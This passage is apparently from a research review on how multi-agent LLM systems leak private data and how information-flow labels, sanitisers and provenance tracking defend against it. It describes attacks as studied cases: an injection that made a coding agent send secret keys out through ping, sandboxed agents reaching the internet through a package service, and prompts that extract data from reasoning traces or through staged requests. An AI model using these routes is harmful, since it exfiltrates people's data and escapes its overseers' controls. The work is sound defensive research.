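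Most of AgentLeak concerns agents doing ordinary work. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task included 29 sensitive fields, but the agents needed only three. Five models attempted each task twice, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated to a worker. AgentLeak counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared in a channel.

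| Where the data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final answers but increased them in the messages and memory. In 41.7 per cent of the two-agent runs, the messages or memory contained a leak but the final answer did not. An audit of final answers would miss about 61 per cent of the runs with any leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7 per cent as the share of violations such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all two-agent runs, including those without leaks.

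Half of the tasks behind these totals included an attack, but the results were almost the same without one. In the attack-free runs, messages leaked data 69.3 per cent of the time, memory 46.4 per cent and final answers 26.6 per cent. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, messages leaked in only 28 to 35 per cent of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to attacks, but that can't be the reason, because the 69.3 per cent figure also comes from runs without attacks. The smaller test probably used easier tasks or a different set-up. These agents seem to have over-shared with each other in somewhere between a third and two-thirds of ordinary tasks.

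Leak rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in its messages in 28.1 per cent of runs and in 3.3 per cent of its final answers, while the rates for Mistral Large were 96.2 per cent and 47.5 per cent. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

In a separate set of attack-free tasks, filtering the final answer cut leaks in answers from 48 per cent to 1 per cent, but leaks in the internal channels stayed at 31 per cent. Instructing the agents to protect privacy cut leaks in answers to 19 per cent, but internal leaks only to 29 per cent. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for the internal channels. It reduced internal leaks from 31.5 per cent to 2.4 per cent, but lowered task success from 78.6 per cent to 73.9 per cent.

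### More agents and different wiring

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 of AgentLeak's tasks with up to ten agents, which can show what happens when data travels further than it does in a two-agent test. They arranged the agents in different ways, including a star with one coordinator, a network where every agent could message every other, and a hierarchy with managers and workers.

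How the agents were arranged hardly affected whether a leak happened somewhere (60.6 to 62.8 per cent), but it did affect who received the data. In attack-free runs with seven agents, protected data reached one of the added agents about 35 per cent of the time in a star and about 50 per cent in a hierarchy. With only the original two agents, the figure was zero by definition, because no agents had been added.

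But no arrangement always leaked the most. When Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test in another framework, AutoGen, the hierarchy leaked less than the open network. One likely reason is that agents in AutoGen have to repeat a fact in each message to pass it on, whereas agents in LangGraph, the framework used for the main test, share state. The choice of model mattered even more. Across the larger arrangements, data reached added agents in 57 to 66 per cent of runs with GPT-5-mini and 9 to 12 per cent with Gemini-3.7-Flash.

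In a separate comparison of eight frameworks using the same model and tasks, the leak rate ranged from 43.38 per cent of checked events in AutoGen to 0.29 per cent in Google's Agent Development Kit. A low rate may not mean that an agent was careful, because agents in some of the low-leakage frameworks often got the values wrong when they did repeat them.

Most leaks happened early. The average number of protected values that agents disclosed per run rose from 0.02 after one turn to 0.21 after three, but only to 0.32 after twenty. When one agent asked another to confirm or restate a specific detail, the reply disclosed protected data 25.9 per cent of the time, while no other kind of turn exceeded 2.7 per cent. A monitor with limited time could therefore check the opening handoffs and requests for confirmation first.

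### A sanitiser that considers the recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a tool, RECONS, that edits messages before they reach the recipient. It looks for sensitive values, determines whether the recipient is allowed to have each one, and changes those that aren't allowed. It encrypts an account number into another number of the same format, replaces a name with a pseudonym, and rewrites a diagnosis in vaguer terms. If none of these works, it deletes the value.

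RECONS was compared on 405 tasks with two simpler methods, Presidio (an open-source data loss prevention tool) and a filter that deletes every sensitive value it detects. The comparison also included a version of RECONS that used a fixed list of permitted fields and ignored the recipient.

| Method | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
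| Delete everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list | 29.81% | 100% |

Without any sanitiser, 96.7 per cent of the unauthorised disclosures went through. RECONS, which checks the recipient, removed most of them and, unlike the deletion filter, left nearly all the legitimate disclosures alone. The fixed list stopped almost as many leaks and let slightly more permitted data through, so checking the recipient added little in this test. It might matter more in an office, where the first-aid officer is allowed to know about Reyes's diabetes but the contractor is not.

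The right-hand column needs some caution because it is based on 303 authorised disclosures, and the difference between RECONS and the deletion filter comes from just ten tasks. Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that no authorised disclosures remained when they used no sanitiser, which is odd if nothing altered the messages.

Of the disclosures that RECONS failed to stop, 95.5 per cent were values it never detected. It missed far more contextual information, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, than names or account numbers. The remaining disclosures were 55.7 per cent for contextual information, 23.3 per cent for formatted identifiers and 17.6 per cent for names and similar values. Better rules about who may receive sensitive information can't prevent the disclosure of text that the detector doesn't recognise as sensitive.

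RECONS also did worst on tool arguments, where 43.9 per cent of unauthorised disclosures remained. It checks recipients only when one agent messages another or reads shared memory. For tool calls it relies on the list of permitted fields, even though the arguments of an email call include the recipient's address. The developers of RECONS would need to add a check of that address to protect the handover note.

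### Reasoning traces

Many models write out a reasoning trace before they answer or act. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested how much private data ends up in these traces. The study gave open models a fictional person's profile, a task such as booking a restaurant, and a question about one detail, such as the person's age. The model had to decide whether sharing that detail was appropriate. Combining 20 profiles, 26 details and 8 tasks produced 4,160 questions.

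Eight reasoning models almost entirely ignored instructions to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, using a placeholder in 5.37 per cent of its traces, and most of the others did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Real private data appeared in 19 to 78 per cent of the traces, depending on the model. In most of the leaking traces that Green and colleagues examined by hand, the model had simply recalled the detail, for instance by noting that the user was 34.

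Models sometimes included their reasoning in the answer, in 5.55 per cent of outputs on average and 26.4 per cent for the worst model. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly that a restaurant didn't need the user's age and refused to give it. It then started reasoning again, this time in the answer, and wrote that the user was 41 before refusing a second time.

Spillage accounted for only 9.4 per cent of the leaking answers that Green and colleagues labelled. In 39.8 per cent, the model misunderstood what the task required or what was appropriate to share. In another 10.9 per cent, it assumed that anyone who asked must have a good reason.

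When Green and colleagues lengthened the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the models leaked less in their answers but more in their reasoning traces. The share of answers without a leak rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, while the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 points. The models became more cautious about sharing data in general, and two of the three more often withheld details they should have shared.

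Green and colleagues also tried replacing the private details in a finished trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. Privacy in the answers improved by 3.13 points on average, but the models' sharing of appropriate details fell by 8.13 points. Some models evidently used the details in the trace to work out what to say.

### Has unread reasoning leaked?

It is hard to say that data in a reasoning trace has leaked if nobody outside reads the trace. The agent must open a file containing Reyes's diagnosis to write the handover note. It may then reason that she has diabetes and that the contractor shouldn't know. Counting this reasoning as a leak would penalise the agent for considering what it should not disclose.

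El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish policy violations from breaches. An agent violates a data-minimisation policy when it copies more data than the task needs, even if no outsider sees it. A breach occurs only when the data reaches someone who shouldn't have it, but extra copies raise that risk because someone could log them carelessly or steal them. The high rates they report for messages and memory mostly measure policy violations. They argue that these alone may violate European law, which requires organisations to limit how they use personal data internally.

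Attackers can extract private details from a model's reasoning traces. Green and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt telling the model to repeat its reasoning. In 24.7 per cent of cases on average, this extracted at least one private detail that a similar attack on the model's original instructions had not.

Whether the trace exposes Reyes's diagnosis therefore depends on who can read it. If the software deletes the trace after the run, or only HR staff can open it, no one new can see the diagnosis. If engineers can read it in a debugging log, her co-workers now have access to medical information that US law bars her employer from telling them. The same applies if the company sends its logs to an outside supplier, or has staff or another model read traces to look for leaks. In those cases the log is a sink, and the company should treat it like any other.

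### Direct disclosure and reconstruction

An agent could in principle reveal a secret without stating it, by leaving clues that a reader could combine. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked whether a reader could infer the protected value from one channel that didn't disclose it, from two such channels together, or from the combined information of two agents when neither had the value alone.

Ogundoyin and Ikram made 179,098 such checks, and a model judge flagged 550 possible reconstructions. They reviewed all 550 by hand and rejected every one. The judge had often arrived at a wrong value. In 60 cases, one of the agents already had the protected value word for word, so there was nothing to reconstruct. The leaks they found were direct disclosures, which other agents then passed on.

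This is good news for anyone building a monitor for ordinary work, but the reviewers checked only the cases the judge flagged, so they would have missed any reconstruction it overlooked. The judge also counted text with an equivalent meaning as direct disclosure, so it might have counted the handover note that mentions Reyes's blood-sugar checks and injections, although the note never names her illness.

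Someone can also reconstruct information deliberately. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite work by Patil and colleagues in which an adversary combined harmless answers from several agents to deduce something none of them had stated. Prompting the agents to reason step by step blocked only 31 to 39 per cent of these attempts.

Direct disclosure can include paraphrases, and the evidence on how often agents paraphrase is mixed. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that 82 per cent of the leaks they detected were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. That percentage appears to be based on only 226 cases. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's main test, exact or structured matching alone identified a disclosure in 57.5 per cent of all checks. But some of those matches came from tool results that the test software had supplied, so they don't show how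 often agents chose to copy.

The type of data probably matters more than any overall leak rate. In the seven-agent hierarchy, Gemini-3.7-Flash passed structured details such as social security numbers, email addresses and salaries to added agents in at most 3.7 per cent of cases, but it passed on internal notes in 36.4 per cent and criminal histories in 63.6 per cent. For that model, at least, the agents were least likely to leak the information that DLP recognises most easily.

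## Can sensitivity labels follow data through a language model?

The sensitivity labels used in DLP stay with the file, so an email that an agent writes from a labelled file starts with no label. In information-flow control (IFC), an older technique from computer security, software labels data where it enters, passes the label on to everything derived from that data, and checks the label before anything goes out. The software doesn't need to recognise the text, so a paraphrase of Dana Reyes's diagnosis carries the same label as the diagnosis. The hard part is working out which data a language model's output derives from.

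### The lattice of labels

Dorothy Denning set out the theory in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. The labels form a lattice, a set with an order and a way of combining any two members. The notation $a \sqsubseteq b$ means that $b$ is at least as restrictive as $a$, so data may move from $a$ to $b$. The join, $a \sqcup b$, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The simplest lattice has two labels, public and secret, whose join is secret.

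A richer lattice suits email better. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list the people who may read a piece of data. If $z$ derives from $x$ and $y$, it takes the join of their labels, which here means that only people allowed to read both may read $z$:

$$\ell(z) = \ell(x) \sqcup \ell(y) \quad\text{or}\quad \text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

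Suppose Reyes's employer gives the fields of her record these labels.

| Field | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Card number | HR, payroll |
| Diagnosis | HR, first-aid officer |
| Leave date | HR, payroll, first-aid officer, contractor |

The paraphrase uses the diagnosis and the leave date, so only HR and the first-aid officer may read it. The copied row uses all three fields, so only HR may read it. The correct note uses only the leave date, so all four may read it.

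Before a message leaves, the software makes a release check. If $R$ is the set of recipients, the message may go only if

$$R \subseteq \text{readers}(z)$$

The contractor may therefore receive the correct note but not the paraphrase, while the first-aid officer may receive either. But these labels don't cover purpose, so they wouldn't stop an agent from including a customer's delivery address in a product-support request to a shop that already delivers there.

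IFC can also track integrity, meaning whether data comes from a trusted source. An integrity rule might stop an agent from making a payment after reading an email from a stranger. Most IFC systems for agents are designed mainly to stop prompt injection, so many of their published results concern integrity rather than secrecy.

### Noninterference

The classical goal of IFC is noninterference, which means that secret data has no effect on anything an outsider can see. Take two starting states, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that differ only in their secrets, and write $=_L$ for "looks the same to an outsider". A program $P$ is noninterfering if

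$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(d_1) =_L P(d_2)$$

A noninterfering agent would send the contractor the same emails whether Reyes's record listed diabetes or no illness. The correct note meets this standard. An agent would violate it by adding "please take the first-aid course before you start" only when a colleague has diabetes, even though that sentence copies nothing from the record.

Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive for agents, because it would more or less forbid an agent from contacting anyone outside once it had read anything secret. They settled for a weaker property, explicit secrecy. For any fixed sequence of actions, it requires that changing the secrets doesn't change what those actions reveal. It ignores what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of actions, so the fixed sentence about the first-aid course would satisfy it. It also ignores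 side channels such as timing. Smartphone trackers and web browsers make the same compromise.

### Why labels creep

In an ordinary program, software can track each variable separately. If a line of code joins "Away from" to the leave date, the result depends on the leave date but not on the diagnosis, which is stored in another variable.

A language model computes each token from everything in its context, including the instructions, the tool results and its own earlier replies. No reliable method exists for determining which of these affected a given word. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. This rule never labels output too permissively, but once the agent reads one secret, the rule marks everything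 it writes afterwards as secret.

The table follows this rule through a five-step run. The file tool returns Reyes's record as a single item, which only HR may read.

| Step | What the agent does | Who may read the new data | Who may read anything the agent now writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the manager's request | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | Opens Reyes's record | HR | HR |
| 3 | Looks up a supplier's opening hours online | Anyone | HR |
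| 4 | Tries to email the correct note to the contractor | HR | Blocked |
| 5 | Tries to ask the supplier about an invoice | HR | Blocked |

At step 4, the release check blocks a note that contains only the leave date and the work to take over. At step 5, it blocks a message that has nothing to do with Reyes. The agent can't recover by reading more public data, because intersecting sets of readers can remove names but never add them, a problem security researchers call label creep.

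In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured label creep in simulated teams of agents, without using language models. The simulation generated random tasks of tool calls that depended on one another (20 calls per task in most experiments) and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data stayed sensitive for the rest of the task. They then calculated the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in an agent that already had it.

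The arrangement of the agents mattered because data picks up labels along its route. In a star, a coordinator passes on every message, so one sensitive message restricts everything the coordinator relays afterwards. With four sensitive calls and five working agents, the share of sensitive calls was about 5 percentage points higher in a star than in an ideal network, where agents contact each other directly when a task requires it. It was about 4 points higher in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring.

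Adding agents and giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them both reduced the spread. More agents also meant more connections to monitor, and in the densest networks these grew with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal network lost some usefulness. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent label creep and that systems also need declassification, a deliberate and authorised lowering of a label. The percentages depend on the random tasks and may not carry over to an office, but the conclusion follows from the rule that labels can only become stricter. Under that rule, any task that must read a secret and then write to an outsider will get stuck.

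### FIDES hides data from the planner

One remedy is to keep the secret out of the model's context. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, does this with variables. Its main model, the planner, chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the planner's context. It adds the fields that wouldn't make the context more restricted and replaces the rest with variable names.

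If the HR system labels each field separately, the planner receives Reyes's leave date and two variable names in place of her card number and diagnosis. It can still write the correct note, and the note passes the release check. It can also send the hidden diagnosis to the first-aid officer by putting the variable's name in the email call. FIDES fills in the value just before the call runs and checks its label against the recipient. If the planner put the same variable in an email to the contractor, a policy that checks the recipient would block the email.

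When the planner needs information from a variable, it can open the variable, which adds the variable's label to the context and restricts later calls. It can instead query a quarantined model, which reads the variable but has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the same restrictions.

Costa and colleagues also propose attaching a data type to each label. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy could let the planner see it even if the source was untrusted. This makes sense against prompt injection, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. It is less suitable for protecting secrets, because one bit is enough to reveal whether Reyes has diabetes.

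They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 goals for an attacker who plants instructions in the data. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The basic planner reads every tool result directly. The injection counts exclude cases that the researchers found AgentDojo had scored incorrectly. The task percentages come from runs without attacks.

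| Planner | Label checks | Successful injections | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Turning the checks on cuts the basic planner's task completion, averaged over the four environments, from 84 to 42 per cent, which gives an idea of how much label creep reduces the work an agent can complete. FIDES with checks completes 50 per cent of tasks. Its lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. The checks are meant to block some of the tasks that still fail, such as banking tasks in which the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

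These figures count successful attacks, not leaks of private data. In the tests, FIDES hid only untrusted data in variables, not trusted data that was confidential, so the results don't show how many tasks an agent could complete if its private data were hidden. The release check doesn't depend on hiding data, however. Cai and colleagues later used FIDES as a baseline for their auditing tool, NeuroTaint.

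The choice of policy matters even more for accidental leaks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, allow an outgoing message if every recipient is permitted to read the data, or if the agent decided to send it without having seen any untrusted text. The rationale for the second condition is that a disclosure was probably intentional if no attacker could have influenced the agent.

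That assumption fails for careless agents. In the Singapore–Korea evaluation, agents often broke safety rules without any attacker. Reyes's manager and her personnel record are both trusted sources, so the either-or policy would let an agent paste her diagnosis into the contractor's email. To stop such leaks, her employer would have to check the recipients of every message, an option Costa and colleagues also describe.

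### How much does a blocked call cost?

According to Kolluri and colleagues, agents with defences of this kind complete up to 30 per cent fewer AgentDojo tasks. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it requires the protected agent to work alone and lets the unprotected one act without approval. Real products often ask a person to approve risky actions. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break the policy, so labels can save people work.

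Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, runs on top of FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate tool calls.

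Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the equivalent for secrets, which would let a user permanently lower the label on private data. They thought that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so PRUDENTIA asks about each call. This suits Reyes's case, since HR might approve telling the first-aid officer about her diabetes, and that approval shouldn't also let the agent tell the contractor.

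### CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) separates a task's control flow (which steps run and in what order) from its data flow (which values pass between steps). Like FIDES, it builds on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan as code, and an interpreter runs the code and checks each tool call against a policy.

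For the handover note, a three-line plan might fetch the leave date from Reyes's record, put it in a sentence, and email the sentence to the contractor. Because the plan is a program, the interpreter can determine that the email uses only the leave date from the record. This restores the fine-grained tracking that a single model context loses. The plan loses this precision if it passes the whole record to the quarantined model to summarize, because the summary could depend on any field.

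Text planted in the record can't add a step to the plan, but it could still corrupt a value, for instance by causing the quarantined model to report the wrong date. CaMeL's plan also can't depend on what the tools return, whereas the FIDES planner can open a variable and change its plan. CaMeL is therefore a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever is on today's to-do list", because the steps depend on what is on the list.

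CaMeL protects secrets only if someone writes policies for them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that without policies, CaMeL keeps its two models apart but does not check data flows. A fixed plan does not prevent a leak if the plan itself sends the whole record to the contractor. Kolluri and colleagues cite CaMeL and FIDES together for the loss of up to 30 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo. That benchmark tests prompt injections, so it does not measure how often data leaks during ordinary work.

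### Dropping the labels that had no influence

Another remedy is to keep only the labels of the inputs that influenced the output, as Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) do in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Suppose an agent has read both Reyes's record and a shared calendar that shows when she is away. If it could have written the same note from the calendar alone, the note doesn't need the record's label.

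The method first runs the model on the full context $C$ to get an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. It then takes a less restrictive label $L'$, keeps only the documents that this label permits, written $C_{|L'}$, and measures how well the model can still predict the same answer. The label passes if

$$U(p(y \mid x, C)) - U(p(y \mid x, C_{|L'})) \le \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the developer sets, and $U$ is negative perplexity. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each token, so it is higher for text that the model predicts less well.

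Suppose that average is 0.80 with both documents and 0.75 with only the calendar. Perplexity rises by about 0.08, from 1.25 to 1.33, which passes if $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the calendar didn't give the date, the average might fall to 0.30. Perplexity would then rise to 3.33, so the record's label would have to stay.

When a label passes, the method discards the original answer, runs the model again on the reduced context and releases the new answer. The rerun makes the approach safe. If the influence test was wrong, the new note may be worse, but the model wrote it without access to the record. Asking a model which sources it used and then releasing its original answer would not give this protection.

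Testing every subset of documents would take far too long, so the method tests labels instead, since there are usually only a few. It finds all the least restrictive labels only if extra documents never make the model's predictions worse. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, so the method may leave some outputs with stricter labels than they need.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on synthetic personal details, news articles and conversations with agents. It found exactly the right label in at least 75 per cent of cases on every dataset. In over 85 per cent of cases from the agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label than a baseline that asked the model to predict the label. They report no loss in output quality. The labelling figures can't be compared with a leak rate, because they measure accuracy and the method doesn't itself block messages.

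Permissive propagation helps most when the agent has read more than it needed. But if the leave date appears only in the personnel record, the model needs that record to write the note, so the note keeps the record's label.

### FlowSeal registers records and checks every release

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that directly targets leaks of private data. FlowSeal keeps a register of sensitive records, each with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. If the agent writes a summary of two records, FlowSeal registers the summary as a new record that inherits the restrictions of both. Code outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares something, and looks up the recipient.

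FlowSeal allows all messages to recipients on a trusted list and stops all messages to blocked recipients. For anyone else, it calls a second language model, the content checker, which receives only the protected records and the proposed message and outputs either "safe" or "blocked". A "safe" verdict declassifies the message, because it releases text that the label alone would have held back. Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly passes it.

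They designed three attacks in which an outsider extracts data through ordinary requests. In their main example, an agent holds a man's mental-health diagnosis and his ex-wife wants it.

- Shared document: she asks the agent to fill in its section of a joint page.
- Record clean-up: she posts a mixture of true and false entries about him and asks the agent to delete the errors, so that whatever remains is true.
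- Split channels: she asks by email for a one-word reply, while a shared page tells the agent to write the details there.

The table compares FlowSeal with two defences from earlier work by Zhang and Yang that only give the agent instructions. The first three rows give the share of sensitive items leaked over 105 scenarios, each run three times. The last row gives the share of harmless requests that the agent completed.

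| | Simple consent instructions | Strict step-by-step instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Record clean-up | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 72.4% |

Shim and colleagues compare FlowSeal's leak rates with those under the strict instructions and its usefulness with that under the simple ones, which makes it look slightly better on leaks. Even so, FlowSeal leaks far less than either set of instructions allows. Its highest leak rate in any test was 3.3 per cent, on scenarios adapted from ConVerse, a benchmark of conversations between agents.

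In another test, the agent ran on real Gmail and Notion accounts. The clean-up attack leaked 34.7 per cent of the items past PrivacyChecker, a defence that gets advice from a model but doesn't enforce it, and none past FlowSeal. The test counted a leak only when a sensitive fact appeared word for word, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

Removing parts of FlowSeal shows where its protection comes from. These figures are for the shared-document attack.

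| Set-up | Items leaked | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

FlowSeal treats every registered record as if the agent had already read it, so the labels alone would block any message to a recipient who isn't cleared for all those records. With a checker that blocks everything, the agent completes no harmless requests, which is the most extreme form of label creep. The labels guarantee that the checker always runs, but telling harmless messages from leaks depends almost entirely on the checker.

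FlowSeal does worse when disclosure is allowed. In another test, the owner of the data was willing to consent, and the agent was supposed to ask and then share the record. With FlowSeal, the agent shared 32.7 per cent of the authorised items, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 per cent under the other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often. The 72.4 per cent figure for harmless requests doesn't reflect this, because those requests never called for sensitive data.

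In FIDES, as in FlowSeal, ordinary code checks each tool call against the policies before it runs. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, but they suggest that their attacks would defeat it, on the mistaken grounds that its language model enforces the policies. An either-or policy like the one Kolluri and colleagues used could let some of these attacks through, but only if FIDES treated the outsider's messages as trusted.

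### What the guarantee depends on

Rewriting data doesn't remove its label. If the agent writes any of the five leaking notes after reading Reyes's record, the note carries the record's label, even in the Base64 version. *APPA* (2026), another IFC system for agents, treats the model as untrusted, so its guarantee is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the model or the model reasons badly. A detector that judges the text can't guarantee this. The guarantee depends on several conditions, each of which has already failed in at least one case.

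The starting labels must be right. In one of FlowSeal's failures, the agent released a health detail that nobody had registered. Labels can also be out of date or incomplete. Costa and colleagues treated only an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely since. This is safe but blocks legitimate messages. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label, which is also safe but makes label creep worse.

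Every route by which data can leave must pass through the check, a principle called complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether a server is reachable. Text hidden in a code file instructed the agent to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

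The same paper discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in separate sandboxes, exchanged messages and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. The developers had restricted direct connections, but the service could make requests on the agents' behalf. A label check on the email tool would be equally useless if the agent could write Reyes's diagnosis to a shared folder that the contractor can open.

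The enforcing code must also work. The Copilot bug of January 2026 let labelled emails into answers although their labels were correct.

### Letting a model lower the label

Labels were supposed to replace a model's fallible judgement with a rule, but FlowSeal uses a model to decide when to waive that rule. This is the most serious objection to FlowSeal, because declassification must be sound too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using models this way because nobody can state exactly what they will allow, and an attacker can look for inputs that fool them. FlowSeal's proof excludes the checking model's mistakes. Shim and colleagues report that the model's main weakness is paraphrase, which is the problem that labels were meant to solve.

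They reply that the checker has a much easier job than the agent. It compares a message with a known set of records, while the agent has to work out what a stranger wants and whether a request is really a request for data. The attacker also can't talk to the checker directly or keep it from running. The results support this, since the same attack extracted 52.2 per cent of the items from an agent with strict instructions and 0.5 per cent from FlowSeal.

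The checker isn't fully isolated, though, because an agent may copy an attacker's words from a shared page into the proposed message that the checker reads. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their threat model, so their tests don't show whether such text could cause the checker to output "safe".

Developers can limit the damage from a wrong verdict. In *APPA*, a classifier may label unlabelled data, but only within a ceiling someone declared beforehand. HR could similarly let a model approve sharing leave dates with contractors, but never diagnoses. A company could also have a person approve each release, as PRUDENTIA does, although people who see many requests tend to start approving them without reading them.

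Even a perfect checker would block the correct version of Reyes's handover note, because FlowSeal's checker must block anything derived from a protected record and the leave date comes from one. To get the note through, HR would have to register the date separately and authorise the contractor to receive it. FIDES needs the same field-by-field labelling. Once HR has done that labelling, a system that hides the other fields can release the note without using a model to check it.

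## Can an auditor trace a disclosure back to its source afterwards?

Labels only help if someone sets them up before the agent runs. Many companies won't have done so, and will learn of a leak only when somebody complains. Suppose Dana Reyes finds out that the contractor knows about her diabetes. Her employer then needs to establish which message disclosed it, which record the information came from and who else received it. An auditor can't do this without the data's provenance, the history of where it came from and what the agent did with it.

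NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, uses the log of a finished run to reconstruct where information came from. In their tests, it traced copied text reliably and reworded text fairly well. It did badly when a message only covered the same topic as a source, which often happens in an office.

### Three kinds of flow

Cai and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a source can affect a sink.

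- Explicit content propagation: part of what the source returned appears in the sink's arguments, either word for word or in other words. In one test scenario, a web page instructs a research agent to work a confidential patient note into its memo without quoting it. The memo then describes the patient's lung cancer and treatment.
- Implicit control influence: the source changes whether the agent makes the call, or what arguments it uses, but none of the source's content appears in them.
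- Asynchronous provenance reuse: the source and the sink belong to different sessions, or the data passes through long-term memory on the way. In one scenario, an agent stores a revenue forecast of $84.6 million, and days later another session retrieves it for a report.

Implicit influence has a formal definition. Let $\Pi$ be the real run and $\Pi'$ the run that would have happened if the source had returned something neutral. The source influenced the sink call at step $j$ if

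$$\text{tool}_j \notin \Pi' \quad\text{or}\quad \text{args}_j^{\Pi'} \neq \text{args}_j^{\Pi}$$

That is, the call disappears or its arguments change. The paper's main example is a poisoned search result containing an instruction for an agent to send its findings to an attacker's web address. This example is fairly weak because the address appears in both the search result and the call, so a plain text search would connect them. A better example is the handover note, where the request that the contractor take a first-aid course appears only when a colleague has diabetes.

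### The provenance graph

NeuroTaint records each tool call as a node in a graph, along with its arguments, its session and the sources whose data it may carry. Each link between nodes holds a taint label, which identifies the original source, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The graph matters most when data passes through memory. Suppose an agent opens Reyes's record on Monday to plan the rota and saves a line to memory about her illness and leave dates. On Thursday, a new session retrieves that line and writes the handover note. The personnel record doesn't appear in Thursday's log, so an auditor with only that log could trace the note no further back than the memory entry. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves it, which connects Thursday's note to Monday's record.

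NeuroTaint runs its check when an agent makes a sink call, so retrieving labelled text doesn't raise an alarm. It collects every source that the graph connects to the call, then tests whether each source's content is in the call.

### Four tests for copied and reworded text

The tests run from the cheapest to the most expensive and stop at the first match.

The first test uses a canary, a unique string planted in the data so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a copy. NeuroTaint adds a random identifier $\kappa$, such as "NT-7f3a-9c2e", to whatever the source returns, and then looks for it in the sink's arguments:

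$$\sigma_1 = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa \text{ appears in the sink's arguments} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

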